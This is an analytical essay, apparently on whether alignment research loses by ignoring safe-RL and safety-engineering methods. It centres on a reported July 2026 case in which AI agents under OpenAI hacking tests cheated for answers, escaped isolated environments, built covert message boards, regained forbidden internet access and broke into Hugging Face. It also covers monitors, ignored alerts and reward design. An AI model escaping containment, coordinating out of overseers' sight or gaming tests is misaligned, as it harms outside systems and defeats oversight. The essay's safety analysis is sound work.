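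A safety method that works on current models may fail on more capable ones. Developers often penalise or limit a language model's KL divergence from a trusted model during training. This divergence measures how much the two models' action probabilities differ. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* shows that such a constraint stops being reliable for advanced agents when the trusted model only predicts what a careful person would do. If the agent always takes an action to which the trusted model gives probability p, the divergence for that choice is ln(1/p). For a harmful action with a probability of one in 1,000, this is 6.9, so a limit of 5 would prevent the agent from always taking it. But in an unfamiliar situation, the predictor may be unsure and give the same action a probability of one in 20. The divergence is then only 3, and the limit allows it.

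### Duplicated work and borrowed methods

If the separation is harmful, researchers should sometimes have duplicated each other's work. The debate research is the best documented case, but nobody has estimated how much time the duplication wasted. Merging the fields would not end duplication, since control engineers rediscovered Nagumo's condition at least once in work that did not involve alignment researchers.

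Examples of borrowing between safe reinforcement learning and alignment are clearer than examples of reinvention. *Safe RLHF* used an existing algorithm, and it appeared four years after Safety Gym but only one year after OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. Barrier functions took longer to reach language models. *CBF-LLM* appeared eight years after the 2016 paper on cruise control, although for most of that time there was no widely used chatbot to filter. These dates suggest short delays, but they cover only methods that crossed over, not useful ones that nobody has borrowed.

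Another test is whether borrowed methods work better than the ones a field already has. Several did in the experiments described earlier. An adjustable multiplier beat fixed penalties for a chatbot, a guardrail based on reachability beat a classifier that warned too late, and constrained training made a household robot much safer. But in each case the borrowed method's developers ran the comparison, and they may have tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals.

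The evidence for borrowing formal verification is weaker. *Alignment Gaps* says that current tools can verify properties of networks with hundreds of millions of parameters in seconds, but its source is a private conversation. Even with tools that fast, someone would still have to write the specification.

### A break-in by AI agents

Whether a familiar method would have prevented a real failure matters more. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environments and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. They shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised inside a service for installing software.

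OpenAI had several warnings:

- **Late May:** A team saw an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using a message board. They decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.
- **5 July:** The agents' activity had brought down the software service, so the security team opened an investigation. It later rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and the tests resumed.
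- **8 July:** Agents set up a new board and regained internet access.
- **10 to 12 July:** Agents found login details online and broke into Hugging Face.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the break-in the next day.

The failure set was unusually easy to define, because the agents were not supposed to contact outside systems at all. The isolated environment already enforced that rule, but the agents got around it through flaws that nobody knew about. A safety filter that relied on the same mistaken model of the network would have missed those flaws too.

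A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have been more independent. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so an earlier version might have done worse. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had let the tests continue after the June alert.

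OpenAI also found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. Even so, if one run in 20 led to an attack without these protections, 10,000 runs with them would still produce about five attacks. OpenAI already had these protections and similar monitors but had not used them in this evaluation, so the incident does not show that its researchers needed control theory.

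Hazard analysis looks more useful. In June 2026, before the break-in, Carlucci and colleagues had warned that a command to stop an agent might come too late, that warnings might not reach the person in charge, and that safeguards might not match a model's abilities. They also found that companies' published plans did not specify who had the authority to pause or restrict an AI system. After the incident, OpenAI introduced clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

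The match is easier to see in hindsight. One part of the analysis alone produced about 50 findings, and Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards. Their scenario also involved coding agents rather than hacking tests. Still, an analyst with access to OpenAI's procedures would probably have asked who needed to know about unauthorised messages before the tests restarted. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen signs of it in May. As with Challenger, a report would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

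**A better objective.** OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and nothing for stopping, cheating is worth trying even when it will probably fail. If the agent instead gets 0.2 for stopping and loses 1 for a failed attempt to cheat, cheating is worth trying only if it works more than 60 per cent of the time. But the agent would then also give up on any task it had less than a 20 per cent chance of solving honestly.

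OpenAI is now training models to recognise broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely. This should help, but accurately rewarding a model for stopping requires knowing which tasks are impossible, and the hardest hacking tasks may have no known solution.

A better scoring rule for the test would not have been enough by itself. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that a public version of the test also checked how an agent found the answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the further attacks earned no extra score. OpenAI thinks this behaviour may have come from training, which it found had reinforced a growing tendency in models to probe their surroundings for ways to cheat. This part of the failure is more a problem for alignment than for safe reinforcement learning.

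METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. OpenAI's claims about which safeguards would have worked therefore rest mainly on its own tests.

### Where the cost probably lies

Alignment researchers' neglect of hazard analysis seems harmful. The incident closely fits the engineers' complaint, and a basic analysis takes little effort compared with the harm of missing warnings for two months. We can be only moderately confident in this conclusion because it relies heavily on one incident, and better procedures might not have made staff stop the tests. The shortage of work on recovery is probably also harmful for agents that spend money or change files, though the evidence comes from small simulations.

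It seems harmless that people who study chatbots seldom read about contact forces, or that people who design factory robots seldom read about jailbreaks. This is the most certain of these judgements because the systems fail in very different ways. The exception is robots that take spoken instructions, whose designers need to know about both. It is much less clear how much chatbot researchers lose by ignoring barrier functions, because the proofs do not carry over to language models but some of the algorithms might.

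A better estimate would need more than one failure. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* surveys 52 incidents involving AI agents and language models, which could be a starting point. Researchers could give safety engineers and alignment researchers only the information available before each incident and ask what they would have changed. If the engineers often recommended an effective safeguard that the alignment researchers missed, or the reverse, that would be much stronger evidence that the separation is costly.
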